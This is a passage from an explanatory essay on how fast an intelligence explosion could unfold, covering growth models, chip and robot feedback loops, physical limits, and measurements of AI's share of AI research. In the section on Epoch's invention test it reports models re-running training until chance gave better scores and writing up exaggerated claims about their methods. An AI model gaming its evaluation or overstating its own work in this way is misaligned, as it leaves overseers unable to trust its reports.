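He says that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. It also leaves out the shortage of computing power for experiments and training, so it addresses only one of the objections. The rate at which AI gets cheaper to run matters most. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest rate and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

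The high figure for automation is uncertain because METR's tasks are mostly about software, and Tadepalli assumes that longer research tasks follow the same pattern. Some work may be hard to automate for reasons other than its length. Choosing which line of research to pursue can take just an hour, for example, but Cunningham and colleagues mention a lack of "taste" as one reason AI might need human help. They judge that the feedback in 2026 is still too weak to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

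### Faster software and broader ability

Acceleration can also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which occur when AI can improve only some parts of its own software. If training a model takes two equally expensive processes and AI can make only one of them cheaper, even making that one free would only halve the total cost. Some parts are also close to their limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

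The second interval depends most on whether better AI research leads to better ability in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow ability to improve algorithms from broad ability at useful work. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ability. A company's software could therefore become explosively more efficient while its systems improved slowly at medicine or law, and these systems would not be superhuman in nearly every intellectual field.

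A shortage of data could keep automated research from accelerating itself. Chan and colleagues report that by 2028 the supply of text on the internet will be growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Reinforcement learning gets around this in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. AI research is similar, because a system can change an algorithm and soon test whether it works better. In biology, checking an answer may require an experiment on living cells, and automating the research does not make the cells grow faster.

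## How short a round of improvement can become, and where it stops

When r is above 1, each doubling in the research equation is quicker than the last, without limit. Solomonoff's series of doublings in computer speed has the same property. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, and the twentieth takes two minutes. In those two minutes, someone would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips.

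Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four then take 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years, as before, and every later one takes ¼ year. Growth accelerates at first and then becomes an ordinary exponential, though a very fast one that multiplies speed by 16 every year:

| Shortest possible doubling | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings | Eventual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
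| No limit | Just under 4 years | Just under 4 years | Infinite by year 4 |
| 3 months | 5.25 years | 7.75 years | 16-fold |
| 1 year | 11 years | 21 years | 2-fold |
| 2 years, so no acceleration | 20 years | 40 years | 1.4-fold |

If no round can be shorter than three months, the equation no longer contains an infinity, but a millionfold gain still takes less than eight years. The length of the second interval depends much more on how short a round can get than on whether the equation contains an infinity.

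### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

The series that starts with two years is Ord's simplified version. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and he included the money needed to buy the machines. His model has two equations:

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

- c is the size of the computer science community, machines included, with the human community counted as 1.
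- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, set to 1 at the start.
- R is yearly spending on machines, as a share of what it would cost at the start to match the human community.
- A is 0.173, chosen so that a community of size 1 halves the cost of computing every four years.

More spending and cheaper computing enlarge the community, and a larger community lowers the cost of computing faster. The model begins when machines have just matched the human community, and the community's size reaches infinity after 4.6 years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Spending a hundred times as much shortens the wait by a factor of less than five.

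Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion then and $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from 2025 makes R 0.1, which puts the infinity at about 2036. He took this infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, and expected at least hundredfold growth in those 11 years. He also allowed about ten years to get from one human-level machine to ten thousand. His second interval is therefore about 21 years, if a research community a hundred times the size of the human one counts as superhuman.

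In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) asked how little feedback would produce infinite growth. He supposed that computers add to the world's knowledge at a rate proportional to their total computing power. If that power rises in proportion to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially. If it rises with the square of knowledge, knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time. The square is plausible because knowledge could both improve each computer and increase the number of computers.

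Four years later, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he calculated when x reaches infinity if dx/dt = x^p. The date can be very distant when p is only slightly above 1, so proving that growth is singular does not by itself show that anything dramatic will happen soon. If x starts out growing at a rate that would double it every two years, it reaches infinity in 2.9 years when p is 2, 29 years when p is 1.1, and 289 years when p is 1.01.

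### Ord's two conditions

Solomonoff and Moravec assumed that a better machine speeds up research the instant it improves. Ord points out that real improvements come in rounds, because developers must finish building a better system before it can help with the next one.

Ord also uses the symbol r, but for the exponent in dA/dt = kA^r, which equals 1 + λ − β, whereas the returns to research effort are λ/β. Both numbers are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so the threshold is the same, but the values usually differ. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, Ord's exponent is 1.5 and the returns to research effort are 2. With the averages that Chan and colleagues used, both are 1.39 because β is almost exactly 1.

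Ord's main distinction is between generation time and doubling time. A round that takes one second and doubles a system's ability has the same doubling time as a round that takes two seconds and quadruples it. Doubling time can therefore fall even if the rounds never get any shorter. Here every round takes a year, but each improves the system by the square of the previous factor:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
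|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in that round | 2-fold | 4-fold | 16-fold | 256-fold | 65,536-fold |
| Doubling time | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Total improvement | 2 | 8 | 128 | 32,768 | 2.1 billion |

The doubling time halves at every step, as it does in Solomonoff's series. But only five rounds fit into five years, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one, even after a hundred years.

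Ord proves that growth by rounds is singular only if it meets two conditions:

- The lengths of all the rounds, added together, come to a finite time. He calls this the Zeno condition.
- The system's ability eventually passes every finite level if the rounds go on for ever.

Rounds that last 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year, and so on, meet the Zeno condition because they add up to two years. Rounds that last 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, don't meet it because their total length has no limit. About 12,000 of them fit into the first ten years, but infinitely many can't fit into any finite time, and larger improvements in each round can't compensate for this. If the rounds do shrink fast enough, the same small improvement in each is enough for total improvement to grow without limit in a finite time.

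Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can shorten rounds towards zero, so he regards super-exponential growth without a singularity as the default. He describes a plausible course in four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
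4. The system approaches some ceiling, and growth levels off.

For example, suppose each round doubles a system's ability. The first round takes a year, and each later one is 10 per cent shorter than the one before, until rounds last a month. The second phase then takes about nine years, during which growth rises from 2-fold a year to about 4,000-fold a year.

An explosion is hard to recognise while it is happening, because whether growth is singular depends on how the rounds behave indefinitely, and measurements cover only a finite stretch. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the rounds are still getting shorter.

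He also warns that some measures can become infinite without much happening. As a system's reliability approaches 100 per cent, for example, the average time between its mistakes goes to infinity. METR's time horizon is a similar measure. An infinite horizon would mean that a system never fails at the kinds of task METR sets, though it might still be bad at learning from a few examples or at having original ideas.

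### From seconds to decades

Estimates from Ord and from Davidson and colleagues show how much the length of a round varies with what is being improved:

| What changes | Length of a round |
|---|---|
| The scaffold, a program that prompts an AI model and gives it tools | Seconds |
| A leading model, trained from scratch | About 3 months in 2025 |
| Chip design | Weeks to start production, about a year to match the existing stock of chips |
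| The number of chip factories | Years |
| The basic method of printing chips | Decades |

The fastest rounds of improvement probably achieve the least. An AI agent could rewrite its own scaffold thousands of times a day, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. The time it takes to train a model is a more realistic minimum for a round, so three months is a reasonable figure for the example above.

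Companies could shorten training too. If a better method halves the computation a model needs, a company can train a cleverer model in the same time or an equally clever one in half the time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a central guess that software efficiency has to double about five times before research goes twice as fast. Halving the training time takes one more doubling, so progress still accelerates, but the whole cycle runs twice as fast only after about six doublings.

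The delay is longer if automation arrives suddenly, while training still takes months. In a simple model that starts with software improving about ten times faster than it did in 2025, the time until software becomes infinite is:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | 4.3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months, if improvements take effect at once | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Months, if the first training run takes 100 days | 27 | 16 | 10 | 4.6 |

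If the first run takes only 30 days, the 16 months in the second column become 10. Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training has already become much shorter or companies find large gains that need no retraining. However, the model assumes that training time can shrink indefinitely, which Ord doubts.

### Chips, factories and robots

If the software loop is too weak to accelerate, the slower loops might still do so. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three, and give very rough figures for each:

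| Loop | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves software | 50% | 10^12 |
| AI improves chip technology | 65% | 10^6 |
| AI and robots make more chips | 80% | 10^5 with energy collected on Earth |

They put the chance of acceleration at 75 per cent for software and chip technology combined, and at 90 per cent for all three loops. These figures leave out regulation and war. The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, whereas the supply of new ideas may not grow in proportion to the number of researchers. If the robots also get even slightly better at building robots, growth accelerates.

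In one scenario, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows down, and further progress has to wait for new chips and factories. The length of that wait depends on how fast industry can grow.

The most detailed estimate comes from Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He used the American government's 2017 tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast they could expand if machines did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it produced. Output would double about every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. If people consumed half the output, doubling would take 20 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes, and because extra factories are useless without workers.

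In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) also estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. They expect the growth rate to double after one to five such doublings, as robots get cheaper to make. Fruit flies, which have brains as well as bodies, can double their numbers in days, so Davidson and Hadshar think machines might eventually do so in days or weeks.

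The loop can double yearly only once it is complete, and completing it takes time. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double for the first time, even if human-level AI is available from the start. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot output now doubles about every three years and can't grow much faster until companies build new factories. Binder's calculation also assumes that AI can do all the physical work in these industries, but his examples of what robots can do are folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes.

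Even so, these loops are fast compared with the centuries in the original claim. If software stopped improving and superhuman intelligence needed a thousand times as much computing power, computing power would have to double ten times. That would take ten years at Binder's rate and thirty at the present growth rate of robot production. The second interval would last several centuries only if the industrial loop were very weak or superhuman intelligence needed far more computing power than this.

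### A century in a decade

Technology could also advance very quickly without a feedback loop. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress at the recent rate into ten years would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year. They allow for ideas getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating one another's work.

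MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious scenario starts when AI research effort equals that of all human researchers. They assume that training runs then stop growing and that no software feedback loop appears. Cheaper and more numerous AI systems still increase research effort fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the required increase in research effort from 600-fold to 10,000-fold. The increase in the cautious scenario is still about a thousand times larger than that.

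That margin is large, but it depends on cognitive work being able to replace most physical work in research. They reply that average progress could be very fast even if some fields made none. A great deal of new mathematics and computer science could make up for having no new medicines, and researchers could put enormous effort into planning each experiment and analysing its results.

An average is less helpful to someone who needs a particular technology. If better minds required a new way of printing chips, and that took twenty years of factory tests, a century's worth of mathematics might not shorten the wait much. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* makes a related objection. It accepts that automated research could quickly make AI far better than human experts, but doubts that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main obstacle to radical new technologies.

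### Physical ceilings

Every loop must stop somewhere. The limit for software in the table above comes from a comparison with human learning, which Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) presents as a rough estimate:

1. Training the first AI as good as the best humans takes about 10^29 operations.
2. A human brain performs about 10^24 operations in growing up, so software could become 100,000 times more efficient just by matching human learning.
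3. Evolution probably didn't find the best possible way to learn, and a further gain of perhaps 10^7 might be available.
4. The total is 10^12.

The third step is close to a guess, and the first may already be out of date. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train some of the models that advanced the frontier that year. If the first AI at this level needs only 10^26 operations, the possible gain falls to 10^9, because software has already made part of the improvement.

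Chips can improve about another hundredfold with present methods, according to Davidson and colleagues. They could improve about a millionfold before approaching the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. Making more chips could add another factor of 10^5 on Earth, and a further factor of 10^9 if machines captured all of the sun's energy.

The gains in ability might be less impressive than these numbers suggest. Each recent numbered GPT model has taken about a thousand times as much effective compute as the one before, as in the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A gain of 10^12 therefore equals four such steps, and 10^9 equals three. Two steps separate GPT-2, which wrote fluent nonsense, from GPT-4, which could answer questions about law and science. Three or four more steps beyond the best humans could well produce a superhuman mind, but nobody has shown that each step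 would add as much ability as the earlier ones.

A gain of 10^12 is only forty doublings. At one doubling every three months, software would reach its ceiling in ten years, so the period of very fast growth could be short.

Ord adds that an explosion may stop well below the limits of physics. The best possible neural network might be much less intelligent than some other program running on the same chips, and a system good at improving neural networks might never discover that program. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn new facts, and it couldn't predict chaotic systems such as the weather far in advance.

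### Data from beyond the human level

Today's models learn largely from what people have written, and no one has written down how a superhuman mind thinks. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) identifies two ways this could slow progress. First, companies now improve their data by paying experts for demonstrations or by copying the work of good programmers, but AI systems that surpass the experts must create better examples themselves. Second, millions of web pages and programs explain or use the transformer, but a design that an AI invented last week has only one description, and current models learn badly from so little.

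Forethought argues that this would delay an explosion but not prevent it, because it would slow every stage by about the same factor. If successive steps would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and each now takes 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so each step is still shorter than the last.

But the handicap might grow as AI moves further from anything people have done. In this example, each step takes three-quarters as long as the last, so a handicap that grew by a third at every step would cancel the acceleration. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, predicts that the need for data will definitely slow an explosion, because AI must first master the process of researching new models. Forethought agrees that the need for data would slow an explosion, but nobody knows by how much,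 since no AI system has yet had to learn a whole research field without human examples.

### Chollet's argument about environments

The AI researcher François Chollet raised a more basic objection in a 2017 essay. He argued that intelligence isn't a quantity stored in a brain that one can simply turn up. It depends on a body, an environment and a culture:

1. A mind solves problems only with the senses, tools and knowledge around it. A human brain in the body of an octopus would probably not survive for long.
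2. Most of what people can do comes from civilisation, including books, laboratories and other people.
3. A better brain in the same surroundings therefore soon meets limits that are outside the brain.
4. So a machine that redesigns only its own mind can't set off an explosion.

Chollet also pointed out that science already improves its own tools and methods, yet needs ever more researchers to keep advancing at about the same pace. This is the problem of ideas getting harder to find, and whether it prevents an explosion depends on r.

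Chollet's premises about brains are plausible. A person as gifted as John von Neumann would not have discovered quantum mechanics in the Stone Age. But AI systems would start with our civilisation's books, computers and laboratories, and could add to them. Millions of copies that share their results would also form a culture of their own, so their environment would improve along with their minds. Chollet's argument is strongest where the environment changes slowly, as it does when researchers need a new particle accelerator or a ten-year medical trial.

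A limit set by the environment does not have to be near the human level either. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that in some fields the best researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their colleagues, despite having similar brain sizes and educations. Those colleagues have access to the same journals and much the same equipment, so better minds can clearly achieve more in the same environment. The human brain also had to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and neither restriction applies to a data centre. It would be a strange coincidence if the highest useful level of intelligence were just above the level that evolved under those restrictions.

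## What AI contributes to AI research so far

By the skilled-human standard, the second interval has probably not begun. But AI systems already do some of the work of AI research, and several groups have measured how much. These measurements can show how close companies are to automating research completely and whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come faster, though they can't directly give the length of the second interval.

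### How long a task AI can finish

A model's time horizon, as METR defines it, is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The best model in March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a month of full-time work in autumn 2027 and a year in autumn 2028.

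METR needed new tasks because models could already do nearly all of the old ones. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, describes the problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and had only guessed how long people would need for many of them. In January Cotra had forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought this was much too low. The November figure is close to her original forecast, although it comes from different tasks.

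Everyday research is messier than a test with checkable answers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in November about its own staff's work. Without human help, AI agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours, so their horizon on this work is roughly two or three hours, a tenth of METR's highest figure. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at checking training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

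The difference is larger at a required success rate of 80 per cent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's data are then 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. One such extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September. Naam's central figure for OpenAI is a 133rd of that, or about 12 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

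Some of the difference may have other causes. Researchers may ask for things nobody could do. Anthropic may also be well ahead, but it publishes less data and barely appears in Naam's comparison. Still, extrapolating METR's trend probably makes full automation look closer than it is.

### Choosing experiments

An agent that programs well can still waste scarce computing power on pointless experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well models choose experiments on eight new research problems, in areas such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt went as follows:

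1. The model under test described an experiment in words.
2. A second AI system, the same one in every attempt, wrote the code, ran it on a single chip and reported the result.
3. The model drew its conclusions and proposed another experiment, until it had used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours had passed.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, many from leading laboratories, who worked with the same coding system and limits. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best result became the standard for comparison. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2.

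The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed about 17 hours of chip time to match what an expert did with 40. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since.

Models have become much quicker at reaching a good result, but their final scores have not improved any faster. Performance relative to the experts, measured by how far a model got with its full 40 hours, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. This steady pace may be partly because higher scores are harder to raise, but a civilisation trying to go beyond human ability needs better results as well as quicker ones.

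Progress on the problems was also easier to measure than progress in most frontier research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four problems are too few to be sure how large the drop is. All the experiments fitted on one chip, but companies need to know what will work in training runs that use many thousands of chips.

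Predicting results would help with that, since a researcher who can predict an experiment's outcome doesn't have to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed half the gap between a naive guess and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90 per cent of it by October 2030. These experiments were also small, so the results don't show whether models can use small experiments to predict the outcomes of large ones.

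Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecast of AI progress. The probability that better choice of experiments alone would produce a singularity rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the ability improves as fast in frontier research as it did on their eight problems.

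### Inventing methods and judging ideas

Forecasters who study automated research often consider new ideas essential to self-sustaining acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the literature, either in these or in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. Most of the better submissions combined published methods. The experts didn't invent anything either. 72 per cent of their submissions combined published methods, and only 8 per cent changed the structure of a method. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

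Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI test in which two models each had to devise a new training technique, using 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique that human researchers had recently developed, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it.

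GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying earlier methods it knew. Its version also slowed training, and at equal running time the gain was only 15 per cent. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups exaggerated how new and useful the methods were, so a person would have to check everything before using it.

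Two newer models had probably learned about the technique in training and still didn't match it, so carrying out a known idea was difficult too. But the test covers only one invention, and it compares the models with a published success. Many people who set out to invent a training technique also fail, and seldom publish their failures. It would be fairer to give several human teams the same 3,000 hours and see how many succeed.

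Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar division of strengths in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already investigated in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both resulting studies. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, though the judges knew the subject well, having studied the same questions themselves.

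Models are also weaker than people at judging research ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing and about 77 per cent for the researchers' agreement with one another. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

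*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models read the literature up to 2025 and write over 90,000 proposals, then compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose broad directions similar to the researchers' but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This method penalises originality, since an excellent idea that nobody published in 2026 would count as a miss. Even so, the results, like those of the other tests, indicate that AI is better at carrying out research than at deciding what research to do.

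### Why more code need not mean faster progress

AI does a large share of the work inside AI companies. According to figures that Chan and colleagues collected from Anthropic, AI's share of the code that the company approved rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

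OpenAI published similar figures in September in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). In its research organisation, AI agents did 3.1 working days of work for every day worked by a person. The median researcher's agents used over $600 of computing a day at customer prices. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under direction, and that it aimed to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

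None of these figures measures progress. Writing code is only one part of research, and making it faster leaves the rest as slow as before. The table shows how much faster a project goes if AI speeds up only the coding:

| Share of project time spent coding | 20% | 30% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall pace if coding goes five times faster | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Overall pace if coding takes no time | 1.25 | 1.4 | 2 | 5 |

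If coding takes 30 per cent of a project, writing the code instantly would make the project only 1.4 times as fast. The remaining time goes on deciding what to try, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. Counting lines of code also treats a line in a simple test script as equal to a line in a difficult change to a training system. And when code becomes easier to produce, people write more of it, including code they would once have thought not worth writing.

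OpenAI makes much the same point about its own numbers. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main limits on progress. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had far more computing power than in 2025. Agents needed a person to intervene at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, and they did very little high-level planning. An agent's working day is therefore worth less than a researcher's. If the two were equal, agents would have roughly quadrupled OpenAI's research effort within a year.

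### Whether progress has become faster

A better test is to measure the pace of progress and work out how much of any change AI caused. METR tried this at Anthropic in the autumn, with access to internal data and staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI's contribution probably caused most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck to further acceleration.

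This is the most direct evidence so far that AI speeds up AI research, but outsiders can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. The increase also depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz reports an estimate of about 1.9 times with recent internal models and an earlier estimate of about 1.7 times.

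If the estimate is right, AI must be doing much more than writing code. Instant coding would double the pace of research only if coding used to take half of research time (see the table above).

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to extra computing power and investment.

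A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). AI may have become more useful between October and late November, or he may have been counting any help from AI, even if it didn't change the overall trend. The October report is stronger evidence because it used a measured index, while he made his remark in an interview about the company's success.

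Anthropic and DeepMind could also both be right, since they may use AI differently and they measure progress on different scales. In any case, doubling the pace once would be a modest change here. It would shorten a second interval of forty years to twenty, whereas an explosion requires the pace to keep rising.

### How near the threshold is

Acceleration in AI progress is self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up without adding people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues judged in July 2026 that AI's contribution to AI research was still too small for this. Chan and colleagues agree, but think the newest systems are probably getting close.

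The research equation gives a rough way to check this. To keep up the pace, research effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling of software quality. With Chan and colleagues' average r of 1.39, the factor is 1.65. Anthropic's figures for autonomous work then give:

1. Suppose AI does its share of the work in no time and people do the rest at their usual speed. An AI share of 1 per cent multiplies research effort by 1.01, and a share of 26 per cent multiplies it by 1.35.
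2. So between March and August 2026 AI raised effort by about a third.
3. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, it doubled 1.1 times in those five months. Effort had to rise by a factor of 1.65^1.1, or about 1.7.
4. AI therefore contributed roughly half of the increase that self-sustaining acceleration requires.

The same calculation shows why the threshold could be near. AI's share would have to rise from 26 to about 57 per cent to raise effort 1.7-fold in the following five months. That 31-point rise is only slightly more than the 25 points of the previous five months, because each extra point raises effort by more as the human share shrinks. If r is only 1, the share would have to reach about 66 per cent.

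The calculation is crude because it leaves out the help AI gives with the other 74 per cent of the work, which would raise AI's contribution, and the time people spend checking AI's work, which would lower it. It also treats all work as equally important. If software at Anthropic is now improving faster than the 4.5-month rate used here, the requirement is higher. Crossing the threshold for a few months would not be enough if AI then took over the remaining work more slowly.

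Forecasts of when AI will do all of the research extend the same figures. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. But the last tasks may be the hardest to automate, and the tests of judgement suggest which tasks those are.

A system could also learn to do all of AI research before it could do the work of a good lawyer or doctor. Self-sustaining acceleration would then begin during the first interval, before human-level AI existed, and would shorten the rest of that interval.

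### What AI researchers expected

AI researchers disagree about how far this could go. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, report interviews from August and September 2025. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to take part:

| Background | Number |
|---|---|
| Current staff of leading AI companies | 7 |
| Former staff of leading AI companies | 4 |
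| Universities | 9 |
| Other industry | 3 |
| Non-profit organisations | 2 |

Seventeen of them expected roughly the same sequence, in which AI would first become very good at programming, then take over more of AI research under human direction, and eventually make discoveries by itself. Several measured this progress by the length of task AI could handle, and looked ahead from tasks of an hour or two to research projects of forty hours or more. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

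Nearly all of them were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as a natural result of automating research, but they disagreed widely about when it might come and how fast it would go. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

They also disagreed about whether companies would release the systems that do the research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. Those who expected secrecy mentioned competition and the value of scarce computing power, while others thought companies would need the revenue. Secrecy would make the second interval hard to measure, because an acceleration would appear in public models late or not at all.

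The interviews show the range of opinion better than they show how common each opinion is. Only one in seven of the invited researchers took part, and Field and colleagues had looked for people who worked on self-improving AI or had thought hard about it. Some of the sceptics may also have changed their minds since, because the interviews took place just before the period in which METR found faster progress at Anthropic, and a few months before the compute multiplier in TasteVal began doubling every three months.

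## Whether every industrial civilisation would go on

The timetables so far apply only if an industrial civilisation keeps advancing, and Chalmers sets aside disasters and bans, which he calls defeaters. But the claim that industrial civilisations usually reach superhuman intelligence within a few centuries also depends on how many would stop on the way.

Many setbacks would only delay the transition. If a war destroys a civilisation's factories and rebuilding them takes 400 years, the first interval becomes 400 years longer, but superhuman intelligence can still follow. Garrett treats safety bans and disasters that force a restart as plateaus of this kind. Only a permanent halt, such as extinction or a ban that nobody ever breaks, would prevent the transition.

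### A small chance every year

Suppose that a civilisation has a fixed chance p of halting for good in any given year. The chance that it is still advancing after n years is (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Yearly chance of a permanent halt | Still advancing after 100 years | After 300 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 22% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 0.004% |

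If the risk of halting for good is 0.1 per cent a year, about nine civilisations in ten would complete a transition that takes 100 years, but fewer than four in ten would complete one that takes 1,000. A longer transition leaves more time for something to go wrong. This weakens the reply that Shostak and others give to doubts about their timetables, which is that even a few thousand years are short in cosmic time. Delays also add risk, and a third of civilisations would halt for good during the 400 years of rebuilding in the example above.

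No one knows the value of p. Dick cites the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that civilisation has a 70 per cent chance of lasting five more centuries, which implies a risk of 0.07 per cent a year. Asteroids and comets account for almost none of this risk, since one impact every 300,000 years that could bring down a civilisation adds only about 0.0003 per cent a year.

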